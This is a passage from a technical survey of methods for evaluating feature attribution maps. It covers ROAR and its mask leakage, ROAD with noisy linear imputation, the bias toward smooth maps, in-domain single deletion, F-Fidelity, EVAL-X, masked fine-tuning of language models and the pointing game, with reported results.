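| Seamless background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

Both rows use the same map and mask. Changing only the visibility of the hole moves the map's result from the worst possible to the best.

Leakage raises accuracy, which counts against a map in ROAR but in its favour in KAR, where the experimenter keeps the top-ranked pixels. Rong and colleagues describe a meaningless map that would have pixels removed from the top of the picture first for one class and from the bottom first for the other. It would get a perfect KAR result, because the retrained network could predict the class from the location of the removed area.

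### How much real masks leak

To measure the mask information, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on masks from CIFAR-10 without any pixel values. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full pictures. They then trained a small network to tell replaced pixels from original ones. This network made almost no errors when pixels were replaced with the mean colour, so the mitigator must have been close to zero.

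Leakage on this scale would help to explain why SmoothGrad ranked last on CIFAR-10 when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but ranked first when the least relevant pixels were. A mask that reveals the class keeps accuracy high in both tests, which lowers a method's score in the first test and raises it in the second.

The 80% figure does not show how much of a ROAR result is due to leakage, since the remaining pixels might have supported a similar accuracy on their own. Making the removed pixels less conspicuous gives a better estimate. For the same SmoothGrad maps, networks retrained without the top-ranked half of the pixels reached 74.95% when the mean colour replaced them, and 67.52% with the less visible replacement that Rong and colleagues designed. Accuracy fell by about seven points even though the new replacement restores some of the original content, which should have made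 the task easier.

That replacement is noisy linear imputation. It treats each removed pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

x = 1/6 × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

The weights add up to 1. If a neighbour is also missing, its value is another unknown, so a computer fills a large hole by solving the equations for all its pixels together. Rong and colleagues then add a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise pixels that exactly equal the average of their surroundings. The method suits photographs because neighbouring pixels are similar (the correlation between direct neighbours on CIFAR-10 is 0.89). The small network was much worse at detecting the filled-in pixels than mean-colour ones.

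Rong and colleagues also tried a generative adversarial network, a kind of image generator, and its replacements were the hardest to detect. But it sometimes invented features, such as new markings on a dog's coat, and produced visible artefacts when most of the picture was missing. It also had to be trained, so they preferred the linear method.

### ROAD, a test without retraining

Noisy linear imputation was meant to stop leakage, but it also reduces distribution shift, which was the reason for retraining. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the resulting test ROAD (Remove and Debias):

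1. Compute a map for each test picture with the trained network.
2. Remove the top-ranked t% of pixels and fill the gaps by noisy linear imputation.
3. Run the unchanged network on the altered pictures and record its accuracy.
4. Repeat for other values of t, and again with the lowest-ranked pixels removed first.

To justify this, they ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 under each version of the test and computed the rank correlation between versions:

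| Rankings compared | Mean colour | Noisy linear imputation | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

With noisy linear imputation, retraining barely changes the ranking of the methods, so Rong and colleagues conclude that experimenters can skip it. *Evaluating Feature Attribution* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same paper, gives an example in which scoring one attribution method takes 43 seconds with ROAD and 100 minutes with a test that requires retraining.

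ROAD also avoids the objection of principle, because it tests the network that the maps describe. The high agreement in the third and fourth rows gives some support to Hooker and colleagues' assumption that the old and new networks use similar features. The support is limited because all eight methods were versions of either Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation.

The agreement between MoRF and LeRF is weaker evidence. Rong and colleagues suggest that leakage might have caused much of the earlier disagreement. If so, the image generator should have produced the most agreement, because its replacements were hardest to detect, but it produced less than the linear method. The generator's artefacts may explain this, or the linear method may help for some reason other than hiding the mask.

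The improvement also did not carry over fully to Food 101, which has larger pictures. With retraining, noisy linear imputation raised the correlation between MoRF and LeRF from −0.26 to 0.26. Without retraining, as in ROAD, the correlation fell from 0.32 to −0.03. Rong and colleagues note that the methods' curves were often so close together that small differences could change their order. They add that perfect agreement might not be desirable, because a method could be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. This is reasonable, since the best orders for necessity and sufficiency can differ when evidence is redundant. But it also means higher agreement does not prove a test has become more accurate.

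### Smoothing a map often improves its score

Fixing leakage leaves another problem. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026; first appeared in 2023) approaches it through the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. For example, enlarging a blurred photograph of a number plate cannot recover digits that the camera did not record.

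Let A be the map, X the picture, and Z the combination of network and attribution method that produced the map. Let Ã be a version of the map that someone has smoothed without looking at the picture, the network or the label. Then:

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

For a given picture, the smoothed map therefore contains no more information about the network than the original did. If it gets a better ROAR score, that score is not evidence of more information.

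Song and colleagues prove that this can happen with a two-pixel example. The pixels X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and the label Y equals X₁. The map gives the higher score to pixel Z, where Z is 1 or 2 with equal probability, independently of the picture. The experimenter removes that pixel by setting it to 0.

| Z | Map | Picture after removal | Is the label still there? |
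|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (0, X₂) | No |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (X₁, 0) | Yes |

The map reveals Z perfectly. A retrained classifier can reach 75% accuracy, because half of the altered pictures still contain the label.

Suppose we now process each map by adding its two scores, giving the first pixel the sum and the second pixel the sum minus a small number ε. The scores always add up to 3, so every map becomes (3, 3 − ε) and no longer contains any information about Z. The experimenter then removes the first pixel every time, which always destroys the information about the label. Accuracy falls to 50%, the level of guessing, so the processed maps score better than the originals under ROAR.

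The example shows that such an improvement is possible, but not that it is likely. The processing happens to favour the pixel that carries the label. If Y equalled X₂ instead, the same processing would leave the label in every picture and raise accuracy to 100%.

The inequality also does not prove that a better score after processing is always undeserved. Reversing the worst ranking produces the best one without adding any information about the network. Smoothing might likewise remove noise from a map and bring its ranking closer to what the network uses. Showing that ROAR rewards smoothness itself requires an experiment on maps that contain no information about the network.

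Song and colleagues ran such an experiment on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They compared removing random single pixels with removing one randomly placed rectangle of the same total area. These are the accuracies of the retrained networks, in per cent:

| Share of picture removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
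| One random block | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

Neither ranking uses the network, but at 90% removal the random block would beat the scattered pixels by more than 56 points in a ROAR comparison. Removing scattered pixels leaves most of the bird's outline visible, while removing a block can hide the whole bird.

In the 2019 experiment, the two best-performing methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, tended to remove whole objects, while the random control removed scattered pixels. Without a control that removes compact areas, it is unclear how much of their lead came from identifying what the network used and how much from removing pixels in clumps.

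Smooth maps can have an advantage in ROAR, which retrains the network. Wang and Wang's comparison of patch sizes showed the opposite when the network stays fixed, so speckled maps can have an advantage in pixel flipping. Either advantage can occur regardless of which pixels the network used.

### Measuring the preference

To see whether this matters for real maps, Song and colleagues smoothed them in two ways. A Gaussian filter replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it. Max-pooling replaces it with the highest score in a 3-by-3 square. They tested nine kinds of map, including controls, on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CUB-200, removing 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, which makes 81 comparisons for each filter. The table shows how often smoothing improved the result by lowering the average accuracy:

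| Test | Max-pooling | Gaussian filter |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

These counts show the direction of the effect but not its size. Some differences were small, and the 81 comparisons share datasets and methods, so they are not independent. The effect was strongest on CUB-200. Grad-CAM was the exception, with inconclusive results on all three datasets, probably because its maps come from a coarse grid and are already smooth.

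The ROAD results show that the preference for smooth maps persists even when the removed regions are less visible. Noisy linear imputation may even favour smooth maps, because it can estimate an isolated pixel well from its neighbours but has little information about pixels in the middle of a large removed region.

Song and colleagues also compared maps without any smoothing. They measured each map's total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values. In a 4-by-4 mask with half the pixels removed, for example, a chessboard pattern has 24 changes between direct neighbours, while a mask covering the left half has only 4. They then fitted a straight line between total variation and retrained accuracy:

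| Share of pixels removed | R² on CIFAR-10 | R² on SVHN | R² on CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for. An experimenter could therefore have predicted most of the ROAR ranking from the smoothness of the maps, without knowing anything about the network. This correlation alone doesn't rule out that smoother methods are also more faithful. Together with the random blocks and the effect of smoothing, though, it makes a strong case that smoothness is responsible for a good part of the score.

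*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proposes InputIBA, a method that adds noise to the image and keeps only the features needed for the prediction. In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, InputIBA came slightly behind Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations, both of which produce smooth maps. Zhang and colleagues suspected that smoothness was the reason, and when they smoothed the InputIBA maps, the gap closed. They concluded that all these methods had found important features. The result may also be a warning about the test, since a filter that used no information about the network was enough to change the ranking.

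### Subtracting the map from the picture

Smooth maps do well partly because a retrained network can use any informative pixel that remains, and a compact mask leaves fewer of them. Park and colleagues propose GOAR, a geometric version of ROAR, to avoid this. It subtracts the map from the picture, which weakens all the highlighted features at once.

If the experimenter subtracts too much, a picture can pass the point where the classes look alike and become recognisable again. Park and colleagues therefore count every picture that the retrained networks have misclassified at any strength up to that point, instead of using the accuracy at a single strength.

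A test of the idea used artificial data with 64 features, each of which averaged 1 in one class and −1 in the other. The gradient of a simple network trained on these data correctly pointed along the difference between the classes, and the test compared it with versions mixed with increasing amounts of random noise. ROAR gave the same result for the clean gradient and the noisy versions, because any remaining feature was enough to identify the class. ROAD's replacement method with retraining also failed to distinguish them, but GOAR separated good maps from bad ones.

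Another trial used tabular data and simple models whose true feature weights could be read off directly. On the Adult dataset, the GOAR result had a correlation of 0.97 with the overlap between each map's top features and the true ones. For ROAR the correlation was −0.75, so maps closer to the true weights tended to get worse ROAR results. On the same dataset, GOAR's correlation with another measure, which checked the signs of the scores, was only 0.15.

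Subtracting a map can still leak information, however, because it leaves the map's pattern in the picture, and a network can learn to recognise that pattern. When Park and colleagues left out the diffusion step, every attribution method appeared worse than a random one, and the retrained networks had learned grid-like patterns unrelated to the objects. The test therefore depends on the diffusion model to remove those patterns, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail when the patterns vary slowly across the picture. Processing CIFAR-10 a single time took three to four minutes, not counting the retraining.

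GOAR also measures the accuracy of a new network, so the objection in principle still applies. In the artificial trial, the right answer was the direction that separates the two classes in the data, and the network's gradient happened to match it. Park and colleagues accept that removing individual pixels is reasonable when the aim is to rank pixels by importance, but warn that it still can't distinguish maps that order the informative pixels differently.

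### What ROAR can still be used for

Song and colleagues would keep ROAR and ROAD but advise against ranking attribution methods by these scores alone. They recommend also reporting total variation, so that readers can see whether the top-ranked maps were simply the smoothest. On this evidence, ROAR is most useful for comparing maps of similar smoothness. A random-block control would also help, and would require no more computation than the random-pixel control that experimenters already use.

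Their evidence for the preference comes from images, where neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. They expect that the bias may take a different form in text, where adjacent words often have little in common.

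## Training one model in advance to cope with missing features

ROAR is slow and can leak the class, while a removal test on the original network gives it pictures with gaps, which it never learned to handle. A compromise is to train one network in advance on pictures with random parts missing, then test every map on it.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, prove that random masks cannot leak the class. With M for the mask and C for the class, the mask information that Rong and colleagues identified in ROAR is

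I(C; M) = H(M) − H(M | C)

H(M) is the uncertainty about the mask, and H(M | C) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the class. If the masks are chosen independently of the picture and its label, knowing the class doesn't help to predict them, so the two terms are equal and the mask information is zero. In the left-or-right task, grey patches land on each side equally often for both classes, so their position alone gives a network no information about the class.

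The proof covers only the mask. If a patch hides the whole object, a network trained on random gaps can infer from the empty rest of the picture that the object is behind the patch. The clue comes from the visible pixels, so this is not leakage, but the patch with the object would still appear unimportant. The problem should be smaller for naming an object than for locating one.

### The in-domain single-deletion score

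Hesse and colleagues used random removal to improve the single-deletion test, which compares a map's scores with the effect of removing one feature at a time. Their in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) works as follows:

1. Divide every picture into a grid of 16 patches.
2. Fine-tune a trained network on the training pictures, blanking one random patch in half of them. The blank consists of zeros, which after the usual normalisation correspond to the average colour.
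3. Blank each patch of a test picture in turn, and record how far the logit of the target class falls. The logit is the raw score that the network computes before converting its scores to probabilities.
4. Add up the map's scores within each patch.
5. Compute the Spearman correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 falls, and average it over all test pictures.

Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the scores. In the earlier example of four additive patches, a map that swaps the two largest contributions gets a correlation of 0.8, and the map that exaggerated the first patch gets 1.

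Exactly half of the training pictures have a patch blanked, which matches the proportion in the test. The experimenter compares each original test picture with 16 altered versions, so the original counts 16 times and each altered version once. The test blanks every patch regardless of the map, so the map doesn't influence which pictures the network receives.

Hesse and colleagues also wanted to compare maps from different networks. Deletion curves are unsuitable for this because they depend on how confident a network is. A rank correlation stays the same when a network becomes more or less confident, as long as which patches matter most to it doesn't change.

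To check the fine-tuning, they blanked the patch in each ImageNet picture whose removal most harmed the prediction. The original ResNet-50's accuracy fell 34 points, from 76.12% to 41.94%, while the tuned network's fell 23 points, from 76.92% to 53.97%. Unfamiliarity with blank patches may therefore account for about a third of the original loss, although the tuned network may also have learned to make better use of the rest of the picture.

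The score depends much less on the replacement value than pixel flipping does. When Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned and tested with random values instead of zeros, the ranking of the attribution methods correlated at 0.99 with the original. With blur, the correlation was 0.96. Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds gave correlations of at least 0.996.

### Results for 23 attribution methods

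Hesse and colleagues compared 23 attribution methods on ImageNet. Among the methods that work with any network, Integrated Gradients with random values as its baseline did best, with a correlation of 0.255 on a ResNet-50. Grad-CAM came close with 0.236. Both correlations are low, and the comparison doesn't include an edge filter or central blob to show how high a map could score without using the network.

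They scored five of the methods twice, once with signed scores and once with absolute values:

| Method on ResNet-50 | Signed scores | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random baseline | 0.255 | 0.125 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.111 |
| Gradient times input | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.073 |
| Gradient times input with SmoothGrad | −0.005 | 0.065 |

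Signed scores did better for the two strongest methods and worse for the other three. Earlier studies had favoured absolute values, which also did better in all five pairs when Hesse and colleagues ran a cumulative deletion test. But when they recomputed the maps after each deletion, the signed versions of the three methods without SmoothGrad did best. They suggest that a score's sign matters more when the altered image is close to the one the map describes, and its size matters more when much of the image is gone. Summing the scores in each patch probably contributes too, because evidence for and against a class partly cancels when a patch is removed, and only signed scores cancel in the same way.

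Fine-tuning changed the ranking less than might be expected. The same test on the original network gave a ranking that had a correlation of 0.89 with the new one. It did change the winner, as the table shows (higher is better in every column):

| Method on ResNet-50 | IDSDS | Same test without fine-tuning | Cumulative deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 |
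| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 | 0.480 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.075 | 0.168 | 0.395 |

Grad-CAM clearly scored highest on the original network, but its score fell by almost a third after fine-tuning, while that of Integrated Gradients hardly changed. Removing one patch instead of many made a larger difference than fine-tuning did. SmoothGrad-Squared, which had scored highest by a wide margin under ROAR, did poorly here.

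BagNet-33, a network designed to be explainable, had by far the highest score, 0.797. It processes small regions of the picture separately and averages the evidence from them, so its explanation is part of how it computes its answer. This design suits the test unusually well, because removing a patch mostly subtracts that patch's evidence. B-cos ResNet-50, an explainable network that does not work region by region, scored only 0.314. After fine-tuning, BagNet-33 was less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50, at 68.37% against 76.92%.

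Attribution methods tended to score lower on more accurate networks. Most scored lower on deeper ResNets than on shallower ones, and lower on a vision transformer than on a ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues see this as evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. But the more accurate networks may combine evidence from several patches more often. Deleting one patch at a time would then reveal less about how they use the image, and a map could get a low score without being wrong.

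### What happens within and between patches

With 16 patches, each patch of a 224-by-224 picture is 56 pixels wide, so the test is even coarser than Wang and Wang's, which used 49 patches. With a finer grid of 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to separate reliably. Hesse and colleagues reject choosing interesting pixels to remove, because the choice would depend on the picture's content and could reveal the class.

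Like other single-deletion tests, the score also leaves out interactions between patches. Hesse and colleagues reply that only the network itself is an exact explanation of its behaviour, and that there is no single correct way to simplify it. Their argument justifies using single deletions as one simplification among several, but not treating a map as wrong because it divides shared credit differently.

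### F-Fidelity: removing several features at random

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) remove several features at once but limit how many. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with up to a fraction β of the features missing at random. To test a map, they remove a random selection of its s highest-ranked features and record whether the tuned copy still gives the right answer. They repeat this several times and average the results. The score is the fall in accuracy, which is large for a good map. They also compute a companion score by removing low-ranked features instead.

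The share of the top s features that they remove is

α = min(α₀, βn / s)

where n is the total number of features and α₀ is the share the experimenter would like to remove. Suppose a picture has 100 patches, β is 10% and α₀ is 50%. If s is 10, the test removes five patches. If s is 40, half would be 20 patches, but the limit allows only ten, the most that the model encountered during fine-tuning.

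Once the test reaches this limit, raising s further leaves the number of removed patches the same. The test now chooses them from a larger set that includes less important patches, so accuracy falls by less. Zheng and colleagues prove that the peak of the curve can therefore show how many features belong to the most important group. In the example, the peak would give the exact number if the group has at least 20 patches. The proof assumes that all features in a group have equal influence and that the map already ranks the groups correctly.

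Zheng and colleagues checked whether the test ranks better maps higher. They took maps from established methods and replaced more and more of their content with random noise. Maps with less noise should rank higher, so the expected order is known. The table shows the correlation between that order and the results of four tests that remove top-ranked features, all on ResNets. A correlation of −1 means the test ranked the maps in the correct order, and 1 means exactly the reverse.

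| Pictures and maps | Ordinary removal | ROAR | Random removal, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the maps in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order. A preference for smooth maps can't explain this, since noise makes a map less smooth. Zheng and colleagues suspect leakage, or networks that failed to train properly. Fine-tuning made a difference only in the hardest case. In the other three rows, random removal without fine-tuning did as well as F-Fidelity, so removing fewer features seems to have helped at least as much as fine-tuning. When they removed low-ranked features instead,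 all four tests ranked the maps correctly in every row.

Recognising added noise is easier than comparing two attribution methods that make different kinds of error. The experiment shows that ordinary removal and ROAR can fail even at the easier task, but it does not show that F-Fidelity would succeed at the harder one.

On two text datasets, ordinary removal already ranked the degraded maps almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring how quickly a model's accuracy falls as random features are removed. If it falls slowly, ordinary removal is enough.

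### EVAL-X: a separate evaluator

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, developed their test in response to a more extreme form of leakage. Some explanation methods train two networks together. The first selects a few features of the input, and the second predicts the class from those features alone. The first is meant to learn to select informative features, but the two can develop a code instead. L2X, one such method, identified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy when the second network received only one pixel per picture, because the first network had already recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position.

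Jethani and colleagues prove that one feature is enough for such a code if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes. MNIST meets the second condition, with 784 pixels per image and ten classes. ROAR would not detect this, because a network trained on the selected pixels could learn the same code.

EVAL-X instead trains an evaluator q that never sees the selections during training. It hides each feature with a probability of one half and adjusts q to maximise

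E[ log q(y | x with random features hidden) ]

where x is the input and y its label. The experimenter then gives the evaluator only the features that an explanation selects, and measures its accuracy. For L2X on MNIST, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, close to guessing among ten digits. On chest X-rays, where about half the patients had an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. Jethani and colleagues' own method, REAL-X, which trains its predictor on random selections too, kept 86.7% on MNIST.

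A perfectly trained evaluator would give the true probability of each class for any set of visible features. To see how close EVAL-X comes, Jethani and colleagues used artificial data with 11 features and trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible sets. EVAL-X gave slightly lower results than these models but ranked the explanation methods in the same order.

Random training works less well for larger inputs. If each of 784 pixels has an even chance of being visible, nearly every training picture shows between 350 and 434 of them. A picture with one visible pixel is far outside that range, so part of the fall to 11.4% may be due to distribution shift, which random training is supposed to prevent. The conclusion about L2X still holds, because one pixel can't contain enough of a digit to identify it. But if an explanation selected 50 pixels, it would be harder to tell how much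 of a low score was due to the explanation and how much to the shift. Madsen and colleagues' method, described below, avoids this problem by varying the share of hidden features from 0 to 100%.

EVAL-X also measures how well the selected features predict the label in the data, without using the model being explained. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits this with film reviews. One of its methods chooses words using only the predicted label and the statistical association between words and labels. With ten words per review, these explanations reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X, high enough that the test would not flag them as a code. The words may well be good evidence of a reviewer's opinion, but the classifier may not have used them.

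### Whether the adapted model is still the same model

The most serious objection to all these tests is that they examine a model other than the original. Hesse and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning had changed their ResNet-50. The probability of the target class differed by an average of 0.049 between the original and tuned models, compared with 0.133 between the original and VGG-16, a different kind of network. Grad-CAM maps differed by 0.047 before and after tuning, and by 0.193 between the two kinds of network. Individual channels in the last convolutional layer also responded most strongly to much the same pictures as before.

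This evidence shows fine-tuning did not turn the ResNet-50 into an entirely different network. But VGG-16 is a lenient comparison, because it has a different design and is less accurate. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned for as long without blank patches would show how much of the 0.049 is due to the blanks. An average can also hide large changes on a few pictures, and two networks can give similar probabilities for different reasons.

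Fine-tuning is also meant to change how the network responds to missing patches, which is what the test measures. A network that recognised cats only by their ears would have to learn to use the whiskers when a blank patch covers the ears. Removing the ears would then lower the tuned network's score less than the original's, even if the two networks agreed on every complete picture.

The change matters little for comparing attribution methods, because Hesse and colleagues compute both the maps and the drops on the tuned network. It matters more to someone who wants to check a map of a classifier already in use. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes MCal, a correction that takes less computation and calibrates a model's outputs to reduce the bias that masked inputs cause. MCal needs the model's raw output scores, which users of commercial language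 models often can't obtain, and it doesn't correct other errors in the model or the data.

### Putting the adapted model into use

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) avoids the objection by using the adapted model for the task itself. Madsen and Reddy had earlier worked on Recursive ROAR, which tests a series of retrained models. The later method suits masked language models such as RoBERTa, which are trained to predict hidden words. These models already have a marker for a missing word, but their original training hides only about 12% to 15% of the words, and they tend to lose the ability to handle the marker during ordinary fine-tuning.

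Masked fine-tuning leaves half of the texts in each training batch complete. For each of the others, it draws a masking rate between 0 and 100% and hides that share of the words at random. Across 16 datasets, this did not reduce average performance on complete texts, though training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. On two sets of artificial stories, the larger RoBERTa model sometimes failed to train properly.

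When every word was hidden, models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than always guessing the most common class, while models with masked fine-tuning did at least as well as that baseline. Zheng and colleagues' finding that text models cope well with missing words therefore doesn't hold for every model.

Madsen and colleagues then test maps as in Recursive ROAR, but without retraining. At each step, they also use a statistical test for unusual inputs to compare the model's hidden activations with those for randomly masked texts, because masking the words chosen by a map could produce a text unlike any randomly masked one. The test detected unusual inputs on several datasets for models with ordinary fine-tuning, but rarely for models with masked fine-tuning. Failure to detect unusual inputs does not prove that the inputs are normal.

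The table shows RACU as a percentage, where 0 means no better than random. SST2 consists of sentences from film reviews, and bAbI-2 contains artificial stories with questions.

| Attribution method | SST2, masked fine-tuning | SST2, Recursive ROAR | bAbI-2, masked fine-tuning | bAbI-2, Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4 | 26.1 | 96.3 | 57.8 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 45.3 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 42.0 |
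| Integrated Gradients, signed | 105.6 | not tested | 136.3 | not tested |
| Removing one word at a time, signed | 171.3 | not tested | 136.0 | not tested |
| Beam search | 187.3 | not tested | 139.2 | not tested |

Values can exceed 100 because removing words according to a signed map can take out those that support the right answer and leave those that support the wrong one. The model then does worse than it would with no words. Madsen and colleagues caution that the comparison with Recursive ROAR is imperfect, since the two tests use different models and ROAR can leak the answer.

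Beam search looks for the order of removal that does the most damage, so it is optimised for the same test on which it scores best. This is less worrying than it was for EQO, because masked fine-tuning has taught the model to handle missing words. But the result still shows only which words the model needs when others are missing.

The method doesn't transfer directly to models that write text one token at a time. Madsen and colleagues leave those to future work, but suggest that telling an instruction-following model that some of the text is redacted may be enough.

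## Checking maps against the places people mark

Localisation tests check whether a map puts its highest scores on the object that people have marked. If a photograph shows a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" should score highest on the dog and the map for "cat" on the cat. The experimenter needs only a trained classifier and pictures with marked objects, and large collections of these pictures exist because researchers use them to train object detectors. The tests don't involve removing pixels or retraining a network, so neither distribution shift nor class information leakage can distort the result. Their limitation is that they compare the map with the contents of the picture, not with the behaviour of the model.

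### The pointing game step by step

The best-known localisation test comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. They had developed a new attribution method and wanted to know whether its maps could pick out one object in a crowded scene. Their pointing game works as follows:

1. Choose a picture and a category of object that people have marked in it. Compute the map for that category, whether or not the classifier would have predicted it.
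2. Find the map's highest point.
3. Widen each marked area of that category by 15 pixels.
4. Count a hit if the point falls inside any of the widened areas, and a miss otherwise.
5. For each category, divide the hits by the total number of hits and misses.
6. Average these accuracies over all categories.

The 15-pixel margin allows for methods with coarse maps. One method in the comparison produced maps only 7 pixels across on their shorter side, so its highest point could land just outside a small object through rounding alone. The margin also makes small objects much easier to hit, because it expands a square of 30 by 30 pixels to 60 by 60, which has four times the area.

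Averaging over categories stops common objects from dominating the result. If the maps hit 90 of 100 people and 1 of 2 toasters, pooling all the cases gives 89%, while averaging the two categories gives 70%. The category average can be misleading on small samples. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, used a software package that scores a category as 0% if none of the pictures contain it. Largely for this reason, Grad-CAM scored 48.9% on the first 100 pictures of one collection and 57.1% on the first 1,000.

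### The original results

Zhang and colleagues used 4,952 photographs from the VOC07 collection and 40,137 from COCO, which has 80 object categories. People had marked the objects with boxes in VOC07 and with traced outlines in COCO. A box usually includes some background in its corners, so a hit on VOC07 does not always mean the point was on the object.

Their method, Excitation Backprop, starts from a category's output and passes credit down through the network. Each neuron shares its credit among the neurons that feed it through positive weights, in proportion to weight times activity. A contrastive version also computes a map for the opposite category, such as "not an elephant", and subtracts it. They compared both versions with the input gradient, Deconvolution, LRP and class activation mapping on three networks. These are the accuracies (in %) for one of them, GoogLeNet:

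| Map | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the picture | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Input gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Class activation mapping | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation Backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Excitation Backprop, contrastive | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

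The networks are long out of date, and the first row, which gives the score for always pointing at the centre of the picture, is now the most instructive. That score is 69.5% on VOC07, because many subjects are large as well as central. LRP scored 72.8% on GoogLeNet, only 3.3 points higher, and 68.1% on an older network, slightly below the centre score. A reader who saw only the 72.8% might think that LRP had located most of the objects by explaining the network.

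Zhang and colleagues therefore reported a second score for difficult cases, in which the marked areas of the category cover less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other category is present. On the difficult VOC07 cases, the accuracy of always pointing at the centre falls to 42.6%, and the contrastive maps' lead over it grows from 15.6 points to 29.7.

Always pointing to the centre of the image is still a strong baseline for newer networks. Sagemüller and Verdier tested a ResNet-50 on 1,000 VOC07 pictures and measured 90.5% for Grad-CAM and 70.9% for the centre. On the difficult cases, the scores were 80.4% and 41.9%.

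### Why several objects test more than one

In a picture with a single object, a map can score a hit even if it has no connection to the category. A program that finds objects without using the classifier would score as well as a faithful map. With a zebra and an elephant in the picture, the experimenter can compute a map for each animal. If the method produces the same map for both and the animals don't overlap, the map's highest point can lie on at most one of them, so the method scores at most one hit out of two.

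Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found that LRP behaves much like this. Its maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" were almost the same, and each showed both animals. Even maps for randomly chosen categories looked nearly identical to the map for the predicted one. Gu et al. explain that the same neurons are active whichever category the calculation starts from, and that the pattern of active neurons largely determines the map.

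Subtracting the map for an opposite category removes much of what the two maps share. When Zhang and colleagues applied this to Deconvolution, its accuracy on the difficult VOC07 cases rose from 49.4% to 67.7%. The network was unchanged, so many of the original misses occurred because the maps were not specific to the category.

The layer at which a method computes its map also matters. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) report in *There and Back Again* that features depend less on the category the closer they are to the network's input. A map from an early layer may therefore outline every object in the scene. Zhang and colleagues chose the layer for their method using a held-out set of pictures, and they blurred the maps of three competing methods because this slightly improved those methods' scores. Such choices are reasonable, but they tune maps to find objects rather than to explain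 the network.

### When a single pixel decides

The pointing game uses only the highest point of a map. Sagemüller and Verdier show a map for a picture of a dog in which the highest point lies in front of the animal's nose, although the highlighted area includes enough of the head to preserve the classification. Heavy smoothing, which they had applied to this map, tended to push the maximum towards the edge of the picture.

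They corrected this by reducing the scores near the border. Adding this step raised one version of their method from 52.4% to 76.4% on 100 pictures from VOC07. Pointing at the centre scored 71.4% on the same pictures, so a correction that used no information about the classifier moved the method from well below this control to above it.

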